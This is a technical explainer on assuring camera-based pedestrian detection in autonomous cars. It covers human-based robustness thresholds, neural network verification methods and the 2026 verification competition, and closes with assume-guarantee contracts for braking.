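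| Change | ImageNet: accuracy (t_c) | ImageNet: same answer (t_p) | CIFAR-10: accuracy (t_c) | CIFAR-10: same answer (t_p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| Shift in red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
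| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |

Engineers can use these numbers to write a requirement that a program can check: "The accuracy of the car classifier must not fall when frost changes the image by up to 0.84."

Some of the thresholds look imprecise. On ImageNet, people began to change their answers at a contrast change of 0.28, although their accuracy held until 0.77. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy fell first. The brightness thresholds in the paper's text, 0.80 and 0.86, also differ slightly from those in its table.

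Hu and colleagues checked whether the thresholds depend on which photographs they used. They drew two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found that the performance curves didn't differ significantly from the full set's curve. This is fairly weak evidence, because each subset is part of the full set, so the curves were likely to be similar. New photographs would have been a better test.

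### Checking a classifier

To check a classifier, a program repeatedly draws random batches of original images, changes each image within the allowed range, and compares the classifier's performance before and after. For ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, Hu and colleagues used 200 batches of 50 images. Accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy versions, a gap of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. For the classifier to pass with 95% confidence, the upper limit on the gap must be zero or less:

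0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

The limit is above zero, so ResNet50 doesn't pass. It also doesn't pass prediction-preservation, where the gap is 0.0011 and the standard deviation is 0.0045. None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues checked met the requirements with 95% confidence.

That result partly reflects how demanding the check is. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, a classifier would pass only if it were a full percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. ResNet50 classifies 99.53% of the clean images correctly, so its accuracy can rise by less than half a point. The data are also compatible with no loss of accuracy, since the corresponding lower limit on the gap is −0.0055. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ResNet50 meets the requirement. Requiring proof that a component meets the requirement is sensible for safety, but passing would be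 possible here only with a more precise measurement.

The component has to prove that its accuracy hasn't fallen, whereas people were assumed to have lost no accuracy until the data showed a significant drop. A small loss that the experiment couldn't detect therefore counted as no loss. A smaller experiment would have detected the drop later and set a stricter requirement for the component. People might well fail the component's check themselves.

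Hu and colleagues also argue that their check reveals weaknesses that existing benchmarks miss. Their main example is a CIFAR-10 classifier called RLATAugMixNoJSD, which ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for giving the same answer before and after compression. However, the published numbers can't all be right. The classifier was correct on 99.42% of the originals and 96.59% of the compressed images, so it must have been correct on both versions at least 96.0% of the time. Since there are only two possible answers, its agreement must be at least that high, but the reported figure is 93.65%. Another classifier, RLAT, has a reported agreement that is impossibly high, and swapping the two figures would nearly remove both conflicts.

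Another example, involving Gaussian noise, depends on differences of about a tenth of a percentage point, too small to support a ranking. The argument for checking agreement as well as accuracy is still sound, but these examples add little to it.

### From classifying images to detecting objects

An image classifier gives one answer per image, whereas a pedestrian detector has to find each person and also label them correctly. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extend the method to detectors by separating these two tasks. Precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, splits into two factors:

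precision of detection = precision of localisation × precision of classification, given correct localisation

Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes labelled "pedestrian". If 90 of them fit a real object closely enough, and 81 of those objects are pedestrians, the precision is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The online supplement *Metric Decomposition* splits recall in the same way. The split matters more for recall, because a detector can miss a pedestrian either by failing to draw a good box or by giving a good box the wrong label.

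The split lets engineers set separate preservation requirements for localisation and classification. If neither factor falls when frost appears, their product can't fall, so a detector that meets both requirements also meets the requirement for detection as a whole. *Reliability Requirements*, another supplement, proves this for any number of subtasks. The converse doesn't hold, because a gain in one subtask can offset a loss in the other. If localisation falls from 0.90 to 0.85 in frost but classification rises from 0.90 to 0.96, overall precision still rises from 0.81 to 0.82.

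People may tolerate different amounts of change in each subtask. If they could localise objects in frost up to a change of 0.8 but classify them only up to 0.7, the combined requirement would apply up to 0.7. Each subtask has to pass at this lower threshold as well as at its own, because good performance over a wider range doesn't guarantee good performance over a narrower one.

Participants in the experiments first located objects, then classified objects that already had boxes around them. Hu and colleagues say that reusing these results for a related task, outlining each object's exact shape, can cut the experiment time by 33%. But the supplement *Human Experiment* lists only two image changes, artificial frost and brightness, so a team concerned about fog or blur would have to collect its own data.

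Separate scores can reveal differences that a single score conceals. Hu and colleagues compared two detectors on images of people:

| Measure | R101-C4-3x | R101-DC5-3x |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Meets localisation requirement (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Meets classification requirement (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.73 |

A car that gets positions from lidar and uses the camera mainly to identify objects might do better with R101-C4-3x. A car that brakes for any obstacle in its lane, whatever the label, might do better with R101-DC5-3x. The scores in the last two rows measure each detector's robustness to image changes, so engineers would still need to compare the detectors' localisation and classification on clean images. They would also need to know which people each detector misses and at what distance.

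### Comparing networks with people over the full range

Members of the same research group later compared 21 networks directly with 7,718 people, using 14 kinds of image change (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*). Participants chose among 16 categories after seeing each image, again for 200 milliseconds.

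Shen and colleagues plot accuracy against visual change from 0 to 1, once for people and once for the network. They then calculate how much of the human performance the network reproduces:

index = 1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the network's) / (area under the human curve)

An index of 1 means the network is at least as accurate as people at every level of change. Because the index compares actual accuracy, a network that does poorly on clean images can't score well just because its accuracy doesn't fall as the images change.

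Under Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks reached an index of 1 for accuracy, but three did for consistency. These three were also more accurate than people when the visual change exceeded 0.85, where people's performance was falling quickly. Over all 14 kinds of change, no network matched people's accuracy across the whole range, and the largest gaps were for blur. The strongest networks included DINOv2, which dates from 2023, so newer networks may have closed some of the gap.

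The study also gives better evidence that standard benchmarks leave gaps. ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark for damaged images, uses five fixed settings for each kind of change. Its motion-blur images covered only 33% of the range of visual change, compared with 97% for the images Shen and colleagues generated by varying the settings continuously. For frost, the figures were 44% and 100%. A network could therefore do well on the benchmark without being tested on many of the conditions that people can handle.

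Hu and colleagues had suggested that training on the full range of changes might enable components to meet their requirements. Shen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training a standard ResNet-50 further on about 12,000 images:

| Change | Index for accuracy before | Index for accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Frost | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Glass blur | 0.57 | 0.77 |

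The training improved the network's performance considerably, but people still did much better. The training also used the same kinds of change as the test, so the results don't show whether it would improve performance on other kinds.

People responded similarly to four kinds of image noise, and similarly to five kinds of blur. Teams could therefore reuse human results within each group and run fewer experiments. They would still need to test the component on each kind, because networks don't necessarily respond alike to changes that look alike to people. At high noise levels, for example, most of the networks did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

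### Using the requirements in a safety case

Preservation requirements could fill a gap in AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case. SMIRK's robustness requirements had no numerical targets, but a human threshold would make one more definite: "Within 50 metres, the detector's recall for pedestrians in frost of up to 0.84 is no lower than on clear images." The 0.84 comes from the experiment with cars, so the SMIRK team would need to replace it with a threshold for pedestrians in images from its own camera.

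Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* that AMLAS doesn't adequately cover reliability when the operating environment changes. They propose an extension, AMLAS-r, for arguing that a component's performance remains "reasonably unaffected" by changes such as frost or dimmer light. This wording seems to allow a small loss of performance, whereas the 2022 requirements allow none. A requirement that allowed some loss would be easier to meet, but engineers would have to justify the amount.

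The collision budget from the previous section offers one way to limit how much frost may raise the miss rate. If the budget allows a car to miss 2% of pedestrians at close range and the detector misses 1% on clear images, frost can raise the miss rate by at most one percentage point. If the detector meets correctness-preservation for recall, engineers can use the miss rate from clear images for frosty ones. They still have to examine how misses cluster, because frost on a lens affects every frame as the car approaches a pedestrian.

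### A poor component can pass

In the brightness example, ResNet50 met the correctness-preservation requirement with an accuracy of 33%, because the requirement only compares performance on the original and changed images. A detector that never reports anyone would meet both requirements, since frost can't reduce a recall of zero or change an output that is always empty.

The requirement can also favour the worse of two detectors. Suppose Detector A finds 99% of pedestrians in clear images and 97% in frost, while Detector B finds 80% in both. Detector A fails and Detector B passes, although A misses far fewer people in both conditions.

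Hu and colleagues present reliability as only one aspect of correctness, so they don't claim that preservation is enough. Engineers can deal with the problem by also requiring a minimum level of performance on the original images, such as SMIRK's limit of 7% on misses within 50 metres. Human performance could also set that minimum, as it does in the index Shen and colleagues use. But whether a given miss rate is safe still depends on the car's speed, its brakes and how often it encounters pedestrians.

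### Artificial changes and real weather

The experiments use software to imitate frost and other conditions, which gives researchers exact control and an unaltered original image for comparison. Calculating Δ requires that original. Photographs taken in real weather usually have no matching photograph of the same scene in clear conditions.

An artificial change may leave out the features that make real weather dangerous. Fog hides a pedestrian at 60 metres more than one at 10 metres, while a uniform loss of contrast affects both equally. Rain also makes the road reflective, and people put up umbrellas and hoods. CV-HAZOP helps engineers choose relevant changes, but a matching entry doesn't show that the artificial version resembles the real condition. Engineers would have to check this by comparing the component's errors on artificial and real frost.

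Some dangerous differences are in what an image shows rather than in its quality. Within 50 metres, SMIRK's worst failures involved a construction worker who looked unlike the people in its training data. Adding frost or blur to pictures of people like those in the training data would not have revealed this problem. In 2020, Hu and colleagues listed changes of clothing and shadows that cover part of an object as open questions. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only pixel-level changes and that geometric changes need a different one.

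The mixture of mild and severe visual changes can also affect whether a component passes, because the requirement applies to an average over the allowed range. Hu and colleagues sampled the software's settings uniformly, but they note that heavy snow matters less to cars in tropical regions than elsewhere. Engineers could reduce the mixture's effect by checking separate bands of visual change, as the researchers did when they measured human performance.

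### Thresholds for each task and camera

People tolerated frost up to Δ = 0.84 on ImageNet but only 0.61 on CIFAR-10. For JPEG compression, the limits were 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The same Δ therefore isn't equally difficult on every kind of image. Hu and colleagues say that the human data apply only to one task, one distribution of images and one class of changes. They expect that a team could reuse its data for road scenes from the same area if the cameras have the same resolution and image quality.

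A team building a pedestrian detector would therefore have to run its own experiment, and perhaps repeat it after changing the camera. Hu and colleagues argue that this takes little time, because 5,000 answers at 0.2 seconds each take 1,000 seconds, compared with 600,000 seconds for labelling a typical training set. Their figure counts only the time each image is visible. In the later study, collecting answers from five participants for each of 2,000 images took about 5.55 hours, or two seconds per answer. At that rate, 5,000 answers take nearly three hours, still much less than labelling.

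Engineers would need to do more work to set separate thresholds for different groups of pedestrians. Artificial fog might hide a distant child sooner than a nearby adult, so an average threshold could be too strict for one and too lenient for the other.

### People as a standard

The 200-millisecond limit makes the comparison with networks fairer, but it doesn't reproduce driving. An attentive driver can look longer and see a pedestrian move, so thresholds based on a brief glance may underestimate what drivers can recognise. But participants knew they had to look for a car and had nothing else to do, whereas drivers have to search a whole scene and may be looking elsewhere, as the operator in Tempe was.

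Hu and colleagues acknowledge that matching human performance may seem too hard for current components, but argue that a fair comparison requires holding people and components to the same standard. They also say that a component should, at minimum, perform consistently under changes that people tolerate, so a component that meets the requirement may still not be safe enough.

At night, a minimum based on what people can see can be too low, because it allows the component to miss pedestrians whom drivers would also miss in the dark. Engineers could require the car to use a thermal camera or lidar, which can detect people a driver would not see. The US braking rule requires cars to detect pedestrians in darkness as well as in daylight, so a carmaker can't justify missing a pedestrian just by showing that a driver would have missed the same person.

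## What can be proved about a neural network that reads images?

Programs called verifiers can prove that small changes to a single image won't alter a network's decision, even for some networks with millions of weights. No verifier can prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, because the proof would need a definition of "pedestrian" that applies to images. Researchers have tried using a second learned model as the definition, but any error in that model weakens the proof.

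### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often prove is local robustness. It starts from one image, x₀, and a small number ε, and covers every image x whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in x₀. The network f is locally robust at x₀ if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i

Each colour value in an image is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, which engineers rescale to between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/255, each value can stay the same or move up or down by one step. Testing can't cover even this small range. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 values, so the range contains 3⁸¹¹² images, a number with almost 3,900 digits.

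Local robustness resembles the prediction-preservation requirement in the previous section, but it covers the worst case instead of the average, and usually considers much smaller changes than people can tolerate. It also doesn't require the original decision to be right, so a detector that misses a child in x₀ and in every neighbouring image is locally robust there. A proof of local robustness applies only to images close to x₀, and the next frame from a moving car will almost always fall outside that range.

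### Interval bounds and branching

Consider a detector that processes an image of only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5. With ε = 0.1, each can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network has two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = 1 − h₁ − h₂

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The detector reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.65. The original image scores 1, and the verifier has to show that no permitted change lowers the score to 0.65 or less.

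The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2. The method therefore proves only that the score is at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is short of the required 0.65. This calculation sets both h₁ and h₂ to 0.2, which can't happen because h₁ reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.4, and h₂ reaches it only when x₂ is 0.6.

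Branching reduces this error by splitting the problem into parts. If x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.5, h₁ is at most 0.2 and h₂ is at most 0.1. If x₂ is between 0.5 and 0.6, h₁ is at most 0.1 and h₂ is at most 0.2. The score is at least 0.7 in both parts, so one split is enough to prove the property.

The true minimum is 0.8. It occurs whenever x₁ is 0.6, because h₁ is then 0.6 − x₂ and h₂ is x₂ − 0.4, which add up to 0.2 whatever x₂ is. With further splits, the interval method gives a bound of 0.8 minus the width of each part, so proving that the score stays above 0.79 would take more than 20 parts. Splitting the ranges of pixel values works for two pixels, but halving the range of each of 8,112 values once would produce 2⁸¹¹² parts.

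### What current verifiers do

Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. For a number z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never more than z/2 + 0.1. Applying this to both neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.1 + (x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2 + 0.1 = x₁ − 0.3 ≤ 0.3

The x₂ terms cancel, so the method accounts for the fact that one pixel can't push both neurons to their maximum at once. It proves a score of at least 0.7 without any split.

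When this bound is still too weak, verifiers use branch and bound. They split the problem, discard the parts they can already prove and split the rest again. For images, they often split on whether a neuron's output is positive or zero, rather than on a pixel value. Once every neuron's case is fixed, the score is a simple linear formula:

| h₁ | h₂ | Score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2 − 2x₁ | 0.8 |
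| positive | zero | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 |
| zero | positive | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 |
| zero | zero | 1 | 1 |

Constraint solvers handle the same cases without listing them all. They represent each neuron's state with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron h with input z between −0.2 and 0.2, the constraints are h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 0.2a and h ≤ z + 0.2(1 − a). These force h to equal z when a is 1, and 0 when a is 0. The solver searches for the lowest score that satisfies all the constraints. Some verifiers also record combinations of neuron states they have found to be impossible, so that they don't try them again.

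In the worst case, the number of combinations of positive and zero neurons doubles with every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can solve many such problems because the bounds often show that a neuron can only be positive or only be zero, so the two cases don't need to be checked separately. Before attempting a proof, many verifiers search for a counterexample, a permitted image that changes the decision.

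### The 2026 verification competition

Verification researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools from 11 teams. Eight teams took part the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

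The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems involved small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and it solved all of these. Its share of the remaining problems was 91%. Results for some of the other problem sets varied much more:

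| Problem set | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft, from five numbers | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

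The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but it failed to solve more than a third of the problems about tiny vision transformers. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose with straight lines than ReLU is. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, which store most of their weights as plus or minus one to save memory.

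These shares depend heavily on the choice of problems, which the participating teams vote on. The team behind α,β-CROWN supplied several sets of problems and removed images that a simple method could verify. But whoever proposes a problem can also choose a network small enough for the tools. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that a network can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art networks.

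Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Kaulen contributed six classifiers trained in this way. Here are the results for three of them, each on 10,000 test images and with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images | ε | Correct on the original image | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
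| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

From the first row to the second, the permitted change grows from two steps to eight, and accuracy on unchanged images falls by 26 percentage points. In the first row, even a perfect verifier couldn't raise the proved share above 73%, because the property is false for the remaining images. The proved shares come from a sample, so they are only estimates of the shares for new images.

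### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Eight of the 13 tools gave a total of 1,135 answers that the organisers scored as wrong. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 of them, and its author attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late programming mistake. The winner gave one wrong answer. Besides Agate, four tools gave ten or more: NeuralSAT (94), nnenum (58), SuperSimple (14) and ACT (10).

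The published count combines false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, which matter much less. An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a bare answer of "proved" is harder to check. The organisers normally accept a claimed proof if no tool finds a counterexample. Under this rule, they credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, even though it samples inputs and reports a property as proved if the outputs it finds stay within limits, a method its developer describes as unsound.

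There is a similar doubt about the results for vision transformers. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 properties, compared with 123 for the winner. ACT may handle transformers better, but false proofs could also have gone unnoticed, because the α,β-CROWN team had removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample. The team warns that the resulting set may not expose unsound tools.

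Two of the problem sets are meant to catch such errors. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the networks in one set from logic puzzles whose answers he already knew. In the other, the α,β-CROWN team hid counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. The team's own tool made its only error on this second set.

Rounding is another source of doubt, because many verification methods treat numbers as exact but computers round them. A score very close to the threshold can therefore come out on either side. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted range. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it gets full points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. This makes the scoring repeatable, but it doesn't show what the network would do on a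 car's own computer.

In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want every tool to output a proof that another program can check. Engineers then wouldn't have to trust the code that found the proof. This would be especially useful for vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The tool came second and had no answers marked wrong.

### Proofs about object detectors

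A pedestrian detector is harder to verify than a classifier because it outputs many boxes with confidence scores. The competition includes a simplified version of YOLOv2, an early relative of SMIRK's detector. To simplify it, the α,β-CROWN team replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the input to 52 by 52 pixels. SMIRK's images have more than 130 times as many pixels. The simplified network still outputs 845 boxes for each image.

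The property requires at least one box to identify the original object with enough confidence under every permitted change. The best tool proved this in 66 of 72 cases, and no tool found a counterexample. For braking, this corresponds to a guarantee against missed detections in images close to the chosen ones. It doesn't protect against ghost braking, because extra boxes elsewhere don't violate the property. It also covers only the network's raw output, so engineers would have to separately verify the step that discards near-duplicate boxes.

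Full-sized detectors are still mostly too large to verify by proof. *ROSAR* (2024), which concerns a detector for sonar images, calls proofs infeasible in most cases for networks the size of its YOLOX detector. It therefore tests the detectors with adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an image that cause errors. These attacks can expose weaknesses but can't prove that a detector is robust, even when they find no errors.

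Proofs can also cover the position of a predicted bounding box. In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA study a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position from the runway ahead. They require the intersection over union of the predicted and true boxes to stay at or above a threshold under every permitted change to the image. The threshold is 0.5 in their comparison of methods.

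They first use an ordinary verifier to calculate how far each side of the box can move. From these four intervals, they then calculate the lowest possible overlap. The second step needs care, as the 40-by-100-pixel pedestrian box from the beginning shows. Suppose the verifier proves that each side of the predicted box stays within 5 pixels of its true position:

- Plain interval arithmetic combines the smallest possible intersection, 30 × 90 = 2,700 pixels, with the largest possible predicted box, 50 × 110 = 5,500 pixels. The union is then 4,000 + 5,500 − 2,700 = 6,800 pixels and the ratio 0.40, which is too low to prove the property.
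- No single box can be both that large and that badly placed. Cohen and colleagues show that the ratio always rises as a side moves towards its true position, so the worst box must have every side at one end of its interval. Only 16 boxes meet that description. The worst measures 30 by 90 pixels and lies inside the true box, which gives 2,700 / 4,000 = 0.675 and proves the property.

They report that the exact calculation performed better than the plain one in their experiments. They used 40 synthetic images, each 256 by 256 pixels, of one airport in Reykjavík in clear weather, viewed from between 0.33 and 1.08 nautical miles (0.6 to 2 km) from the runway. Going by the published design, the network has about 17 million weights, nearly all in one layer.

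Runways in these images cover between 70 and 706 pixels, at most about 1% of the picture, so small errors matter. If the true box measures 7 by 10 pixels, moving every side inwards by one pixel gives a ratio of 0.57, and moving every side by two gives 0.26.

The permitted changes were also tiny. Random noise could alter each value by at most 0.002 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, about half the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The brightness of the whole image could change by up to 0.02, or about five steps. The network always outputs exactly one box, so it can't report that there is no runway or more than one. The proofs therefore cover where the network places the box, but not whether there is a runway in the picture.

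*COMMIT* (2024) uses sampling to obtain a lower limit on the overlap between the detected and true bounding boxes. It runs a multi-sensor detector on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the median box. The limit applies to this median box and holds with a stated statistical confidence, so a car would have to run the detector many times per frame and use the median too.

### Changes in the scene

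A range of pixel values poorly describes what happens on a road. If a pedestrian takes one step, thousands of pixels may change by large amounts, while most images within ε of a photograph show the same scene with a little noise. Some researchers therefore vary the camera's position. One competition set covers camera movements of, for example, a 4,000th of a degree or a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 70 km/h travels that distance in about half a millionth of a second. The winner solved 99 of the set's 100 problems. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with homographies, the distortions in the image of a flat surface, such as a road sign, when the viewpoint changes.

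A more ambitious approach is to describe the scene with a few numbers and let a generative model, a network that produces images, turn them into pictures. Let s be the distance to an obstacle, z a few numbers that control the rest of the scene, g the generator and f the network that estimates distance. The verifier joins the two networks and tries to prove

|f(g(s, z)) − s| ≤ δ for every s and z in the stated ranges

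The requirement is that the estimated distance is never wrong by more than δ, which an engineer can understand directly. It is also easier to verify, because the joined network has few enough inputs that splitting them is practical.

In one competition set, a generator network draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, using the distance to that vehicle and four other numbers. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, which is only 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. The winner proved 8 of 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. Another set combines a generator with a controller for an aircraft on a taxiway. Its inputs are two numbers for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 properties and finding a counterexample to one. The next section covers proofs that the aircraft stays on the taxiway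 as it moves.

All these proofs depend on the generator. If it never produces images of a child or a wet road, the proofs don't cover those cases, however wide the ranges of s and z are. A counterexample may also be an image that no camera would take. In the vehicle set, the generator and the network that estimates distance were trained together, the first to produce images of vehicles at a given distance and the second to evaluate those images. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about real photographs, and when they disagree, a person has to look at the image to see which one is wrong.

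Engineers can avoid a learned generator by writing down the geometry of the scene and camera. Mitra and colleagues list studies that do this for drones and vision-based landing. People can inspect a geometric model, and it works well for the painted outline of a runway. But to describe the appearance of pedestrians geometrically, engineers again face the original difficulty of defining a pedestrian.

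### A second network as the definition

Neuro-symbolic verification builds the missing definition into the property itself. The engineer writes an ordinary logical statement but lets a second network decide whether a term such as "pedestrian" applies:

for every image x: if g(x) = "pedestrian present", then f(x) = "pedestrian present"

Here f is the detector in the car, and g is the specification network. The competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, gives engineers a standard way to write properties that involve several networks.

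A proof of this statement would show that f misses no pedestrian that g finds, so the miss rate of f can't be higher than that of g. If tests show that g misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians, the same limit holds for f on the same kind of images. The limit for f therefore still depends on testing g. If g never recognises people in wheelchairs, f could miss all of them without violating the property.

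The statement also allows f to raise any number of false alarms. Adding the reverse condition, that f reports a pedestrian only when g does, would limit f's false alarms to those that g also raises. But the two networks would then give the same answer for every image, so the car could use g instead.

Requiring the statement to hold for every image is itself a problem, because most possible images look like noise. A verifier could find a meaningless pattern that g labels as a pedestrian and f doesn't, which would refute the statement without revealing any danger. Restricting the statement to images close to real photographs avoids this, but the proof would again cover only a narrow range of images, as with local robustness. Restricting it to images produced by a generator adds a third network that nobody has verified.

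Independence matters here too, because networks trained for the same job tend to fail on the same images, as experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues showed. If f and g both learned from photographs without construction workers, they may miss the same workers and still agree with each other. A specification network is most useful if it learned from different data and engineers have tested it more thoroughly than they could test the detector.

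### REACT and SemaLens

A vision-language model is trained on images together with text, so it can score how well almost any caption fits a picture. Engineers can therefore describe a concept in words instead of training a separate network for it. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) bases its proposal on this ability.

Their proposal has two parts. REACT uses a large language model to turn English requirements into formal ones. SemaLens then uses vision-language models to check images against them. Their example is an experimental rover that, once it is on a path, must keep moving until it reaches a traffic cone. The process has five steps:

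1. The language model rewrites the requirement in restricted English, a set of sentence patterns with fixed meanings. It produces several versions because the original sentence can have several meanings.
2. REACT looks for situations in which the versions differ and shows them to the engineer. One might be a rover that leaves the path and reaches the cone across the grass. By accepting or rejecting each situation, the engineer eliminates versions until one remains.
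3. FRET, an existing requirements tool, translates that version into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Here the formula means roughly that whenever the rover is on the path, it encounters the cone then or later.
4. REACT checks the complete set of requirements for contradictions and generates test cases from them.
5. SemaLens turns the formula into a small state machine and runs it on a sequence of images. For each image, the vision-language model CLIP calculates how similar the picture is to captions for "on the path" and "encounters the cone". A similarity above 0.4 counts as true.

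In the example, the sequence satisfies the requirement from the third image onwards.

SemaLens has three further functions. The first generates test images from text, for instance to vary the weather in a scene described by a requirement. The second checks whether a set of unlabelled images covers the conditions in the operational design domain, counting an image as "rain" if CLIP scores it as similar enough to that word. The third tries to explain a network's decisions by mapping its internal values to CLIP's. If a network labels something a truck, engineers can check whether it also responded to "metallic" and "rectangular". They might then find out whether an error arose when the network extracted these features or when it used them to decide.

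The rover is the only worked example, and Mavridou and colleagues call their work a research idea paper. They don't measure how often the language model's versions include the intended meaning, how often engineers choose correctly or how often CLIP is wrong. They also don't explain why they chose 0.4.

REACT has the stronger basis of the two because conventional software does much of the checking, and comparing two formal statements doesn't require trusting the language model that wrote them. The main risk is that every version misses the intended meaning in the same way, which no comparison would reveal. Zheng and colleagues recommend several further checks for generated specifications, including whether anything can satisfy them, whether each one traces back to a system requirement and whether they fit the system's observed behaviour.

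SemaLens depends on CLIP just as neuro-symbolic verification depends on its specification network. The state machine applies the formula exactly, but only to CLIP's output. Suppose CLIP wrongly detects a cone in 1% of images, independently for each image. If the rover takes 100 images without ever reaching a cone, there is a 63% chance of at least one false detection, which would make the monitor treat the cone as reached.

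A brake controller also has to distinguish a pedestrian in the lane from one on the pavement, and Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language models still struggle with complex spatial relationships. Engineers would need manually labelled images to find out how often CLIP confuses the two positions, although Mavridou and colleagues present the absence of manual labelling as an advantage of SemaLens.

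## Do guarantees about components add up to a guarantee about the system?

Guarantees about components add up to a guarantee about the system if each component's assumptions hold while the whole system operates. Programs can check the logic that combines the guarantees. The learned component's guarantee is the weak point because engineers have to infer it from samples, which may leave out the conditions that matter.

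### A contract for each part of the car

A contract is a pair of statements: what a component may assume about its inputs and surroundings, and what it then guarantees about its outputs. Assume-guarantee reasoning derives a property of the whole system from such contracts. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in its lane, and its detector reports the pedestrian's distance ten times a second:

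| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Daylight without fog; the pedestrian is in view from 40 metres | Every frame gives a distance within 1 metre of the true one |
| Controller | A distance arrives with every frame | It commands full braking within 0.1 seconds of a frame that gives 20 metres or less |
| Brakes | Dry asphalt | Within 0.1 seconds of the command, they slow the car at 7 m/s² or more |

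The three contracts together imply that the car doesn't hit the pedestrian:

1. The detector's error is at most 1 metre, so any frame taken within 19 metres gives a distance of 20 metres or less. The car covers 1.4 metres between frames, so the first such frame comes no later than 17.6 metres from the pedestrian.
2. The controller may take another 0.1 seconds, which leaves 16.2 metres.
3. The brakes may take 0.1 seconds to respond, which leaves 14.8 metres. The car then stops within 13.8 metres, a metre short of the pedestrian.

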